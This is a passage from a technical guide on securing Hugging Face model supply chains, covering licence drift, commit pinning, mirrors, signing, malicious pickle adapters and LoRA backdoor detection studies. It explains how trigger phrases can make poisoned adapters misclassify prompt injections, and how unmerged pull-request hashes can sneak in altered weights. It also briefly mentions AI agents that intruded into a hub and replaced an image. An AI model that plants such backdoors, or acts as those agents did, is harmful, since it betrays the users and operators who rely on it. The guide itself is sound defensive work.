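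Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, since a training program produces them rather than a person. If it does not, a licence may bind users only as a contract. The licensor would still normally need a user's agreement to change the terms, unless the contract already allows for changes. Gated models would differ in practice, because users who click to accept the terms leave a record of their agreement.

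An irrevocable licence also depends on the publisher's right to grant it. If someone trains an adapter on a dataset licensed only for research, labelling the adapter Apache 2.0 does not remove any restriction the dataset's owner is entitled to enforce. An adapter's licence does not cover the base model either, so the support-ticket service needs permission for both.

### Licence changes that have happened

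In July 2023, Hugging Face changed the licence of Text Generation Inference, a widely used program that loads a language model and answers requests from other programs. Version 1.0 moved from Apache 2.0 to the company's own licence, HFOIL, which required a separate agreement from anyone who wanted to sell the tool as a hosted service. Earlier versions remained under Apache 2.0.

A company that used the tool only for its own product could upgrade without much concern, but a hosting business had to stay on an old version, negotiate or switch to another program. The start-up Preemo published a fork, a separately developed copy, of the last version under the old licence. In April 2024 Hugging Face released version 2.0 of the tool and returned it to the Apache 2.0 licence. For about eight months, a business's rights to use the tool had depended on which version it ran. An inventory that listed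 only the tool's name and current licence would have been wrong for some users during that time.

Stability AI's licence for newer models requires users to follow its acceptable use policy, and a stricter version of that policy took effect on 31 July 2025. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to an unofficial copy of the notice. It also removed 563 LoRA adapters, merged models and other derivatives from the generator, and deleted fewer than 6,000 images.

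The publishers of those derivatives had not changed their terms, and people could still download the files. But anyone who used one of the 563 through Civitai's generator lost that access because of a decision by the company behind the base model. An adapter's users therefore need to follow the base model's terms as closely as the adapter's own.

### Terms lost between models and software

Licence terms can also be lost while the model's own licence stays the same, when a developer builds software on the model and publishes that software under looser conditions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. It reports that in 35.5 percent of the links from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that came with the model.

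The study calls this licence drift, but it compares the licences of connected projects and does not measure how often publishers change their terms. A permissively licensed application built on a non-commercial model counts as drift even if neither licence has ever changed.

Not every such mismatch is a breach. A developer can publish their own code under a permissive licence and have the program download a restricted model separately. The restriction still applies to the model, but users of the application may not realise it. A company that adopts the application faces much the same problem as it would with a breach, because it cannot tell from the licence on the GitHub page whether it may use everything the program downloads.

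The researchers also built a checker with rules for almost 200 licence clauses, and report that it can resolve 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a checker depends on correct licence labels, so it can find a conflict between an adapter and its base model but cannot detect when a publisher had no right to apply a label.

### When the adapter becomes non-commercial

Suppose the support-ticket service stays on version 5 of the adapter, which is commit `7c1e9ab` in the inventory. Northlake releases version 6 under Apache 2.0 as well, then switches to CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that does not allow commercial use, for version 7.

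The company may keep using version 5 in its business or upgrade to version 6. It should not deploy version 7 without a separate agreement. It could argue that sorting its own tickets is not commercial use because it does not sell the adapter, but this argument would be risky because the work supports a paid product.

If the service still loaded the latest version automatically, all its replicas would be running version 7 within a few hours, without any employee having read or accepted the new terms. Going back to version 5 would end the problem but would not undo past use of version 7.

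Northlake might also change only the model card in version 7, in which case the weight files in versions 6 and 7 would have the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who received the file with version 6 could keep using it under Apache 2.0, because the new licence label does not cancel the earlier permission.

The harder problem may be proving which terms applied. If Northlake deletes the repository or rewrites its history, the old model card disappears from the hub. A customer's lawyer who asks about the adapter a year later will find either nothing or a page with the non-commercial licence. The team should therefore save the following while version 5 is still online:

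| Evidence | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| `README.md`, `LICENSE` and any notice file from commit `7c1e9ab` | The terms that came with version 5 |
| The commit hash and the SHA-256 hash of every file | That the service runs the files those terms covered |
| The download log with dates | That the company received version 5 before the change |
| A copy of the model page in a public web archive | That the company did not write the licence record itself |
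| An email from Northlake confirming the licence and its right to grant it | That the label was not a mistake |

The archived page matters because someone with no interest in the dispute holds it, which makes it more convincing than records the company controls. The email is the only item that deals with Northlake's rights, and it is much easier to get while the two companies are on good terms.

OWASP recommends keeping detailed licence records in the bill of materials and auditing them regularly. For this service, the team adds a link to the saved evidence in each line of the inventory. OpenBase has its own licence, so the team also saves the use policy that the licence refers to and checks whether OpenBase can end the agreement. The fallback model, `bitpress/base-8b-gguf`, still has no stated licence, so the company has no clear permission to use it, which is a second reason to replace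 it.

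## Pinning, copying and signing components

The support-ticket service still loads whatever version is on `main` whenever a replica starts. The team can instead pin each component to a commit hash or load it from a mirror, a copy the company stores itself. It can also check a cryptographic signature that ties the files to their publisher. A pin keeps out unwanted changes, but the team would need a mirror to restore a deleted adapter. A signature is most useful when the team wants to accept a new version and needs to know who released it.

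### Why a commit hash fixes the content

An older Hugging Face guide describes `list_repo_refs`, a function that returns each branch and tag with the hash of the commit it points to. A publisher, or anyone who has taken over the account, can move a branch or tag to a different commit, but they can't change which commit a hash refers to. Git calculates the hash from the commit's files, the previous commit's hash, the author, the date and the message.

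For a large weight file, Git stores only a short pointer with the file's size and SHA-256 hash. An example in Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows the pointer changing when a publisher replaces `model.safetensors`. If an attacker changes one number in the adapter's weights, the weight file's SHA-256 hash changes, and so does the pointer. This changes Git's hash of the file list, which in turn changes the commit hash.

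Git normally uses an older method, SHA-1, for commit hashes, which are 160 bits long and written as 40 characters. An attacker would need about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts to find a different file that matches an existing hash, far more than any computer can make. In 2017, however, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They had to design both files together, so a stranger who takes over `northlake` could not use this method to imitate a commit that Northlake had already made. A dishonest publisher could in theory prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash in advance, although Git includes a check for the known method. A team that also records the SHA-256 hash of every file does not have to rely on SHA-1.

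### Whether a pinned download fails safely after a takeover

Suppose a stranger registers the abandoned name `northlake` and creates a new `triage-lora` under it. If the example service then requests commit `7c1e9ab` by its full hash and the new repository does not contain that commit, the download fails. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download* distinguishes a missing repository from a missing revision. The team should treat a missing revision as an alarm, because it means the repository exists but does not contain the approved version.

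If the stranger has uploaded the old history, which can be done with Git commands that Hugging Face provides, the service receives Northlake's genuine files. If the pinned commit is missing, new replicas cannot start. The stranger's files do not reach the service in either case.

This conclusion rests mainly on how Git works. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning but do not demonstrate an attack on a pinned reference. The team can partly test this by requesting a hash of 40 zeros with an empty cache, which should produce the error for a missing revision. For a fuller test, the team can delete a practice repository in its own account, create another under the same name and request one of the old repository's commits.

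The pin has to be the full commit hash. Hugging Face warns that its download function does not accept the seven-character short form. A short form could also be dangerous, because a stranger who controlled the repository could create a branch with the same name, such as `7c1e9ab`. The 16-character placeholder in Saraf and Balassiano's example of a pinned call is also too short. If a branch has the same name as a full hash, Git ignores the branch when someone requests that hash. The team can test whether the hub does the same by including such a branch in its practice repository.

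Pinning a commit hash can still fail in two other ways. Some programs catch a loading error and try again without a revision, which would download the stranger's files. An ordinary load also relies on the hub to look up the commit correctly, and an intruder inside the hub, like the AI agents in July 2026, might be able to return different files for the right hash. The team can detect this by comparing the files with SHA-256 hashes it recorded earlier and stored elsewhere.

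### Correct load calls for the example service

The service needs a separate pin for each repository, because a commit hash from the adapter's repository does not normally exist in the base model's. The short hashes in the inventory have to become full ones:

```python
from peft import PeftModel
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

ADAPTER = "7c1e9ab4d20f86c35e97b1a80d4f62e3c59a7b18"
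BASE = "e04d5129f3b6a71c8d05e24b7f1936ac0d85e7f2"
CODE = "19fb3c8a5e7d2041b96f83c70ae5d1f4b82c9630"

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "openbase/base-8b", revision=BASE
)
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openbase/base-8b",
    revision=BASE,
    code_revision=CODE,
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base, "northlake/triage-lora", revision=ADAPTER
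)
```

`code_revision` is the easiest argument to forget. The example in the current guide to loading models from Hugging Face sets only `revision`, which is enough when the code is in the model's own repository. The code for `openbase/base-8b` is in a separate repository, `openbase/model-code`, so with only `revision` set, the library would fetch and run the latest version of that code.

Loading both the base model and the adapter through the adapter's name makes pinning harder, because the adapter's settings then determine the base model, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains. If those settings don't specify a revision for the base model, pinning the adapter does not fix the base model's version. The example avoids this by loading the base model first. The alternative method `load_adapter`, described in Hugging Face's *PEFT*, also has a `revision` argument.

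A pin can also look correct in the calling code but take only partial effect. PEFT's `AutoPeftModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained` loads an adapter and its base model in one call. In a 2025 copy of the source code from Hugging Face, this function uses the requested revision for the adapter's settings but loads the adapter's weights from `main`. Newer releases may have corrected this, but a team that uses the function should check its installed version.

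For a stricter guarantee, the team can download the whole repository at one commit and then load it from disk. A forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that Transformers does not hold every download to one commit in all its loading functions, whereas `snapshot_download` looks up the exact commit once and uses it for all files. The folder it returns from the cache is named after that commit, so the program can check the result:

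```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

path = snapshot_download("northlake/triage-lora", revision=ADAPTER)
if not path.endswith(ADAPTER):
    raise RuntimeError("The hub returned a different commit")
```

Some tools for other hubs cannot pin a download to a specific commit. According to *swift.hub.snapshot download.snapshot download*, the download function in an older version of the Swift training toolkit accepted only branch and tag names. A team using such a tool has to compare file hashes after each download or use a mirror.

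### When a pinned version disappears

An honest publisher can break a pin when cleaning up a repository. Hugging Face's "super-squash" function merges a repository's whole history into a single commit. According to Hugging Face, this frees storage used by old weight files and permanently removes the earlier history. If Northlake used it, the current adapter would stay online under a new hash, but the company could no longer rely on downloading `7c1e9ab`.

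A publisher can also delete a single large file from storage without rewriting the history. The commit still exists, but it points to weights that are gone. A check that looks only for the commit would pass even though the download would fail.

Old versions can also be lost from the local cache. The command `hf cache prune` deletes every cached version that no branch or tag refers to, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. This can include a version that a program requested only by its hash, so an administrator who runs the command to free disk space could delete the company's last copy of the approved adapter. The `--dry-run` option shows what the command would remove.

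### A hash from an unmerged pull request

A commit hash can point to a commit in the right repository that the publisher never approved. On Hugging Face, outsiders can propose changes through pull requests. The hub stores the proposed commits in the same repository under names such as `refs/pr/3`, and programs can download them.

An attacker could use this to get a malicious version past a careful reviewer. The attacker opens a pull request on `northlake/triage-lora` with altered weights and copies the hash. The attack works even if Northlake never accepts the pull request. The attacker then proposes a change to an open-source program that uses the adapter, pinning it to that hash, under the title "Pin the adapter for security". The reviewer sees the correct repository name and a full hash, and a linter that only checks for missing pins does not flag the change.

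The reviewer can check whether the commit is on `main`. A user's code in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* uses the function for listing a repository's commits, which also works here:

```python
from huggingface_hub import list_repo_commits

commits = list_repo_commits("northlake/triage-lora")
print(ADAPTER in {c.commit_id for c in commits})
```

If the result is `False`, the team should not use the hash until it knows where the hash came from. A contributor may have mistakenly copied the hash of a commit in a pull request instead of the commit that added the accepted change to the repository. In Hugging Face's example, these hashes begin with `18c8778` and `0a6aa91`, respectively. A result of `True` means only that the commit is part of the main history, and a hijacker can add commits there too.

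### Flaws that a pin preserves

A pinned service does not receive the publisher's corrections. If OpenBase fixes a bug in `openbase/model-code`, the example service keeps running the faulty version until an employee changes the hash. The pinned code may also stop working when the company updates Transformers, which can tempt the team to put off updating the library too.

Pinning a library for years preserves its security flaws, including any that researchers discover later, so each pin needs a review date. For example, Red Hat's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe Deserialization in LoRA-GA and CorDA Modules* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PEFT, the library that the service uses for its adapter. The flaw affects methods for preparing LoRA training, so a service that only runs a finished adapter is probably less exposed.

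### How to make a mirror

Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying models to trusted storage for sensitive and production systems, after scanning and verifying them. For the support-ticket service, the procedure looks like this:

1. An employee downloads each repository by its full hash to a separate machine with no customer data or company passwords. `snapshot_download` fetches the whole repository, including the model card and licence that an ordinary load leaves out.

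2. The team scans the files for malware, reads the Python code and chat template, and runs behavioural tests before it admits the version to the mirror.

3. The team records the commit hash, download date, licence and SHA-256 hash of every file. It keeps this record outside the mirror, so that someone who replaces a file cannot easily replace its recorded hash as well.

4. The team changes any settings that still lead to the hub. It copies `modeling_base.py` into the base model's folder and shortens the `auto_map` entry from `openbase/model-code--modeling_base.BaseModel` to `modeling_base.BaseModel`. It then records new hashes for the changed files.

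5. The team stores each version in a new folder that the service can read but not change. Only a few employees can add a version, and nobody overwrites an old one.

6. The team changes the service to load from these folders and blocks its access to the hub.

The adapter's settings may need a similar change in step 4. A forum answer in *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows* shows how to replace the base model's name in `adapter_config.json` with the path to a local folder. The example service loads its base model separately, so it would work without this change, but another program that loads the same adapter might try to fetch the base model from the hub.

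After step 1, the employee can run `hf cache verify` to detect a damaged or incomplete download. The command compares a local folder with the checksums on the hub, and the options `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files` make it treat missing or extra files as errors. The team still needs its own record, because the hub's copy may later be gone or have been changed by an attacker.

Hugging Face can also duplicate a model into another account on the hub, usually almost instantly. It does not allow this for gated repositories or those whose owners have disabled duplication. The duplicate protects the team if Northlake deletes the original, but an outage at the hub would affect both copies.

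Loading a model from a complete local copy may still depend on the hub. Goodhart's *fix*, a 2026 change to Transformers, deals with folders that contain both a full model and an adapter. The library had followed the model name in the adapter's settings instead of using the full model in the folder. A team loading from its mirror might notice this dependency only when the hub is blocked or unavailable.

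Another 2026 change made Transformers require permission before running a text-generation routine from a local folder. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* explains that the library previously required permission only for routines from the hub. With an older version, copying a repository into a mirror could therefore remove the permission check. The team should delete `custom_generate` from its copy if the service does not need it.

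### Offline mode and allowlists

If `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` is set and the mirror lacks a file, the load fails instead of fetching a substitute from the hub. The team should set this environment variable in the container's settings, because the library reads it when the program starts.

Offline mode works only for software that checks the variable. Python code that comes with a model can open its own connection, and other download tools may ignore the setting. A firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic from the replicas stops these connections too. The rule also makes it harder for malicious code on a replica to send customer data to an attacker.

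Companies whose researchers constantly try new models often cannot block the hub, but they can set up the list of approved models that Checkmarx describes, which requires an Enterprise subscription. Such a list would prevent an employee from downloading a lookalike such as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. If the list contains only names, however, employees could still download a new owner's files after an approved name changes hands, so the company also needs pins.

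A proxy that saves every model when somebody first requests it can also be mistaken for a mirror. If a program requests the latest version and the proxy checks the hub for updates, the proxy will pass on any new version, including a malicious one. A mirror protects the service only if new files need approval before being added to the mirror.

### What a mirror costs

The base model in the example has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes about 16 gigabytes and ten versions take 160. On Hugging Face, private storage beyond the amount included in a paid plan costs $18 per terabyte a month, so ten versions would cost about $2.90 a month. A company that stores 200 models with 70 billion parameters each would need 28 terabytes, which would cost $504 a month at the same rate.

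Delivering the files takes more planning than storing them. If all 144 replicas that start each day load the full base model from the mirror, it has to send about 2.3 terabytes a day. The team should keep the mirror close to its servers, or include the base model in the container image and store that image on each machine.

Staff time is probably the largest burden for a small team. If the components in the inventory receive 12 new versions a year and each takes four hours to check, the team spends 48 hours a year on checks. It can skip unimportant updates, but someone still has to read the changes to decide which those are. Someone also has to manage access to the mirror, because an intruder could replace the files there, as OpenAI's agents did with a container image in the company's own package store.

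### How a signature ties files to an identity

A hash shows that a file matches the one the team recorded, but not who made it. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format and tool from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation, adds that information. The tool hashes each file in a model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, and the tool saves the signature in a separate file. A user's copy of the tool recalculates the hashes and checks them against the signed manifest.

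The publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, but then has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by issuing a certificate valid for only a few minutes. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the certificate links a temporary key to that identity, for instance an email address or an automated workflow. The tool signs the manifest with this key and records the signature in a public log. It can then discard the key, because the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

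The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because a stranger who takes over `northlake` can sign malicious files with a personal email address and the signature will still be valid. The user's program must also reject unsigned files, or the attacker can leave the signature out.

Someone else can also gain control of the signing identity. If the expected signer is an email address at a web domain that Northlake lets expire, the domain's next owner may be able to sign as Northlake. A private key does not have this weakness, but an attacker can steal it. A signature also does not show that a version is recent, so an attacker with access to the repository could restore an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, and it would pass the check.

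### How widely publishers sign models

Some large companies have begun signing their models. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signed the Granite 4.0 models it released in October 2025. There do not seem to be reliable figures for the share of models on Hugging Face that have such signatures, but small publishers are unlikely to provide them.

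Hugging Face supports signed Git commits and can mark them as verified. An OpenSSF signature covers the files instead of a commit and remains usable after somebody copies them elsewhere. The load calls in Hugging Face's guide to loading models don't check signatures, so a team that wants a check has to run it separately before the load.

Northlake does not sign its adapter, but the team can still use the tool to sign the approved files in its own mirror. Each new replica then checks the company's signature before it loads the model. This check detects any change made after the team approved the files, but it does not prove that Northlake made them. The signing key has to be inaccessible to anyone who can write to the mirror, or an intruder could replace the files and sign the replacements.

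### Why valid build provenance did not stop malicious packages

The packages released in the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026 carried valid provenance, the signed record of where and how a package was built. VentureBeat reports that all 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages, a popular collection of web-programming tools, met Build Level 3 of the security framework SLSA. That level requires a build service that strongly protects provenance statements against forgery.

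The attackers placed malicious files in a cache that TanStack's build system used for both outsiders' proposals and official releases. When a maintainer later accepted a legitimate change, the release workflow loaded those files. The malicious code then took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and sent packages directly to the npm registry, even though the workflow had skipped its own publishing step because its tests had failed. The provenance statements were genuine and correctly identified TanStack's build system as the origin, but nobody at TanStack had authorised the release.

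Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs told VentureBeat that the crucial gap was the scope of the publishing rights, and called closing it "a one-line configuration fix". According to VentureBeat's own analysis, restricting publication to the approved workflow would not have been enough, because the malicious code was already running inside it. TanStack would also have needed to let only the publishing job request a token, and to start that job without the shared cache. VentureBeat's analysis fits the described attack better.

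The same problem would arise if an attacker entered the pipeline that uploads Northlake's adapter. Malicious weights signed inside that pipeline would carry a signature identifying Northlake. Provenance still helps reject files from an unknown source, but detecting a compromised source requires inspecting the files themselves. The security company Socket flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes of publication by analysing their code.

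Waiting before accepting an update is useful because others can detect problems quickly, and VentureBeat recommends a minimum age of seven days for npm packages. Waiting is less useful for an obscure adapter, because others may not examine it during that week. Model weights are also harder to inspect than code, since a harmful change may show up only in the model's answers.

### Seven events and four ways to load the adapter

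The table below shows what happens when a new replica with an empty cache tries to load the adapter. In the mirror column, the team approved the copy before the event and blocked the hub. In the signature column, the service requests the latest version and accepts it only if a signature from the expected identity covers all files. Northlake does not currently sign, so this column is hypothetical.

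| Event | Unpinned name | Pinned hash | Mirror | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion:** Northlake deletes the repository | Load fails | Load fails | Approved version loads | Load fails, with nothing to check |
| **Re-registration:** a stranger takes the deleted account's name and recreates the repository | Stranger's files load | Load fails, or genuine files load if the stranger copied the history | Approved version loads | Rejects the stranger's altered files |
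| **Transfer:** Northlake moves the adapter to Lakeworks | Redirect works, and Lakeworks controls later versions | Same version loads through the redirect | Approved version loads | Existing signature works, but Lakeworks' own signature needs approval |
| **Re-registration after transfer:** a stranger takes the old name and breaks the redirect | Stranger's files load | Load fails, or genuine files load if the stranger copied the history | Approved version loads | Rejects the stranger's altered files |
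| **Malicious new version:** a hijacker uploads it to `main` | Malicious version loads | Earlier version loads | Approved version loads | Rejects it, unless the hijacker can sign as Northlake |
| **Rewritten history:** Northlake squashes all commits into one | Latest version loads | Load fails if the old commit is gone | Approved version loads | Accepts the files if the signature still matches them |
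| **Licence edit:** Northlake changes the terms on `main` | New version loads, possibly under new terms | Earlier version loads | Approved version loads, with its saved licence | Rejects the edit until Northlake signs it |

The mirror keeps the service running in every row, but its safety depends on how well the team vetted the adapter before approving it. If the adapter was already malicious when the team copied it, the mirror will keep delivering it. A pin would do the same, and the publisher's signature would not help if the publisher or its pipeline had released the malicious version.

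A team can add a pin in minutes, an advantage the table does not show, while a mirror needs storage, access rules and somebody to maintain it. For six of the seven events, a pinned load either delivers the earlier version or stops, and after a deletion no load from the hub would work, pinned or not. A signature check adds little while the version stays fixed, because the recorded hashes already identify the approved files. It helps the team judge the next version, which has no recorded hash to compare against.

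### Which combination to use

For a prototype without customer data, pinning every repository to a full commit hash is usually enough. The developer should choose safetensors files, leave remote code switched off and keep the downloaded folder. If the publisher deletes the model, the developer can continue with that folder or choose another model. A mirror with formal approvals would take more time than dealing with the deletion.

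An ordinary service, such as the support-ticket service, needs both pins and a mirror. The pins identify the versions the team approved, and the mirror keeps those versions available. The support-ticket team copies the adapter, base model and loading code, checks their SHA-256 hashes when a replica starts, and turns on offline mode. It leaves `bitpress/base-8b-gguf` out of the mirror because it still does not know who published the model and has no licence for it. Until the team finds a replacement, the service has no fallback and needs another way to handle tickets when no graphics processor is free.

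A system that helps doctors choose treatments or controls industrial machinery needs stricter protection. Two people should approve each new version, and every machine should check that the version carries the organisation's own signature before loading it. The organisation should keep a second copy in a separate location under different administrators, along with an earlier approved version to return to. If a publisher signs its models, the organisation should check that signature before admitting a new version, and still inspect and test the files even if the signature is valid.

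## Testing a new or changed adapter before accepting it

Pins and mirrors deliver whatever version the team approved, so the team has to test a version before approving it. Suppose version 6 of the adapter appears in Northlake's repository and the company wants to replace version 5 with it. The new files may be Northlake's own work, or an attacker may have uploaded them with a stolen token. Malicious files could contain code that runs on the company's machines as soon as a program loads the adapter, or weights that make the model give wrong answers.

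### Code that runs when a program loads the adapter

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face adapter repository, `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, that contained two pickle files, `lora_weights.bin` and `pytorch_lora_weights.bin`. When Ali opened them on a controlled machine with PyTorch's `torch.load()`, they ran shell commands that report the username, machine name and operating system version. They also read the list of user accounts, collected environment variables and connected to four outside addresses.

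Environment variables are worth stealing because many services keep access tokens and database passwords there. If the example service had loaded these files, it could have leaked its passwords before sorting any tickets. Ali does not report what data left the machine or whether anyone was harmed, and the repository's name suggests it was a test. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. A program that downloads the model by name would bypass the warning that a person might notice on the model's page.

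Several measures protect against this kind of attack, and each leaves something open:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only safetensors weights | Code that runs when a program opens the weights | Harmful weights, Python files, chat templates |
| Keeping `trust_remote_code` off | Python files from the repository running during an ordinary load | Code inside a pickle file |
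| Scanning the files | Known malware and suspicious function calls | Disguised code, harmful weights |
| Loading on an isolated machine first | Theft of real passwords and customer data during the test | Code that waits for a certain date or machine |

Scanners are the least reliable of these. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the common ones look for the names of particular libraries and functions in a pickle file and do not analyse what the code does. They can therefore flag a harmless file that uses a suspicious function and miss malicious code that hides its function calls. The researchers' own tool, which follows how data moves through the code, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. The true number may be higher, since the tool could count only what it recognised.

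Zhao and colleagues classify both safetensors and GGUF as safe from code injection, but this applies only to loading the file. The GGUF malware of November 2026 relied instead on users pasting a command.

A team can be stricter with adapters than with base models, because an ordinary LoRA adapter needs neither pickle nor Python code. If a repository offers the same weights as both pickle and safetensors files, the team copies only the safetensors file. If it offers only pickle, the team can ask the publisher for a safetensors version or choose another adapter.

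### How a small adapter changes a large model

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W of the base model to

W′ = W + BA.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo et al., 2026) writes the added term as (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a number in its settings. The shorter formula treats this scaling factor as part of B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter stores a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 percent as many as W.

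The adapter can make large changes even though its file is small. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every number in it. The rank limits only how many different patterns the adapter can respond to. For each input, A computes 16 numbers, each measuring how strongly the input matches one pattern, and B turns each number into a change in the output.

A single pattern can be enough for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The number for that pattern stays near zero for ordinary tickets and rises when the trigger appears, and B then shifts the answer towards the one the attacker wants. This takes one row of A and one column of B, or 8,192 numbers per matrix, and leaves the other 15 patterns for sorting tickets properly. Real backdoors are less tidy and usually involve many matrices.

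A lower rank can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares adapters of different ranks trained on data that included 25 poisoned examples. The backdoor worked 52.8 percent of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 96 percent at every rank.

An adapter in safetensors format cannot open a network connection or read a file, so it can do harm only through the model's answers. In the support-ticket service, a phrase known only to the attacker could make the model mark a fraud complaint as low priority. If the model also wrote replies to customers, the phrase could make it add a dangerous link, and if it approved refunds, the phrase could trigger a payment.

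### Why an accuracy test misses a hidden trigger

Lelle's adapters ran on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, and sorted prompts into harmless ones and injections, which try to make an AI system disobey its instructions. A clean adapter and a backdoored one each labelled 95.7 percent of 116 test prompts correctly. But when Lelle put the backdoor's trigger phrase in front of the test's 60 injections, the backdoored adapter labelled all of them as harmless.

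The accuracy test missed the backdoor because none of its prompts contained the trigger. Trying every possible phrase is impractical. A tokenizer with 100,000 tokens, the units of text the model reads, allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second.

A defender may not need the exact trigger phrase, because some backdoors also respond to similar ones. Lelle's main trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The Qwen adapters with strong backdoors responded to almost any RFC number but only occasionally to other standards. Adapters trained on the same data for another model, Llama 3.2 1B, instead responded to the opening "per". They even reacted to a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory". A tester who knew only the Qwen result would not have thought to try that word.

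Phrases similar to the trigger do not always set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats an insult when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The study's search method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the insult. A test that checked only the model's answers would therefore have found nothing, though a person reading the phrases might have guessed the subject of the trigger.

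### Searching with a list of test phrases

To detect backdoors, Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of the injections and measured how often the adapter classified the injections as harmless. The test uses the average rate over all phrases, which rises when a backdoor responds to many of them, and the gap between the highest rate and the average, which rises when one phrase works much better than the rest.

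Lelle applied the test to 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. When the list included phrases that resembled the trigger, either figure identified all 30 poisoned adapters, even if the trigger itself was not in the list. After Lelle removed every phrase that mentioned an RFC, the gap identified 25 and the average identified 26. All the missed adapters had relatively weak backdoors, each created with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

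The test raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters, but this was guaranteed because Lelle set the threshold just high enough to clear them. Results on other models are better evidence, since the threshold was already fixed. The test correctly classified all seven adapters on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B and all four on Llama 3.2 1B, but each group contained only one clean adapter, so the false-alarm rate remains largely unknown.

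A second trigger, made of ordinary English words, was much harder to find. When no phrase in the list resembled it, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned ones, so the gap could not distinguish them. The average identified two of the three poisoned adapters. A team facing an unknown attacker is probably closer to this case than to the one in which all 30 adapters were found, because it would not know which words to put in its list.

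### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Scanning an adapter's weights requires no test phrases. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle calculated the size of the change, BA, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, then measured how much these sizes varied within the adapter. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On the 1.5B model, the sizes varied more in every one of the 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1 percent above the highest clean one.

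The method failed on the 7B model. Of 19 poisoned adapters, 11 scored below the highest of four clean ones. The random starting values used in training affected the score more than the poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 such measures, and the best identified nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. Even on the 1.5B model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

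*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a detector trained on labelled examples. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), the team trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones. The detector used 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of four matrices in the model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. It classified every test adapter correctly.

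| Method | Base model | Poisoned adapters found | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle: phrases, some similar to the trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle: phrases, none similar to the trigger | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle: variation in matrix size | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle: best single weight measure | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
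| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues: trained detector | Each of three 2–3B models | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A more serious limitation is that training and testing used the same two kinds of trigger, and every adapter changed only one layer of the model. An adapter from a real publisher may change dozens of layers and have a kind of trigger that was not in the detector's training data.

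The two studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned changes were concentrated in a few directions, and that the overall size of a change was a weak sign of poisoning. Lelle found that size was the best sign and that measures of concentration were nearly useless. Lelle also found that the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward parts of the model, which the other detector does not examine. The adapters had different base models and changed different matrices, so each finding may be right for its own setting. Neither study gives the example company a threshold for an 8-billion-parameter model. To set one, the company would have to train a series of clean adapters itself.

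### Attackers who adapt to the detector

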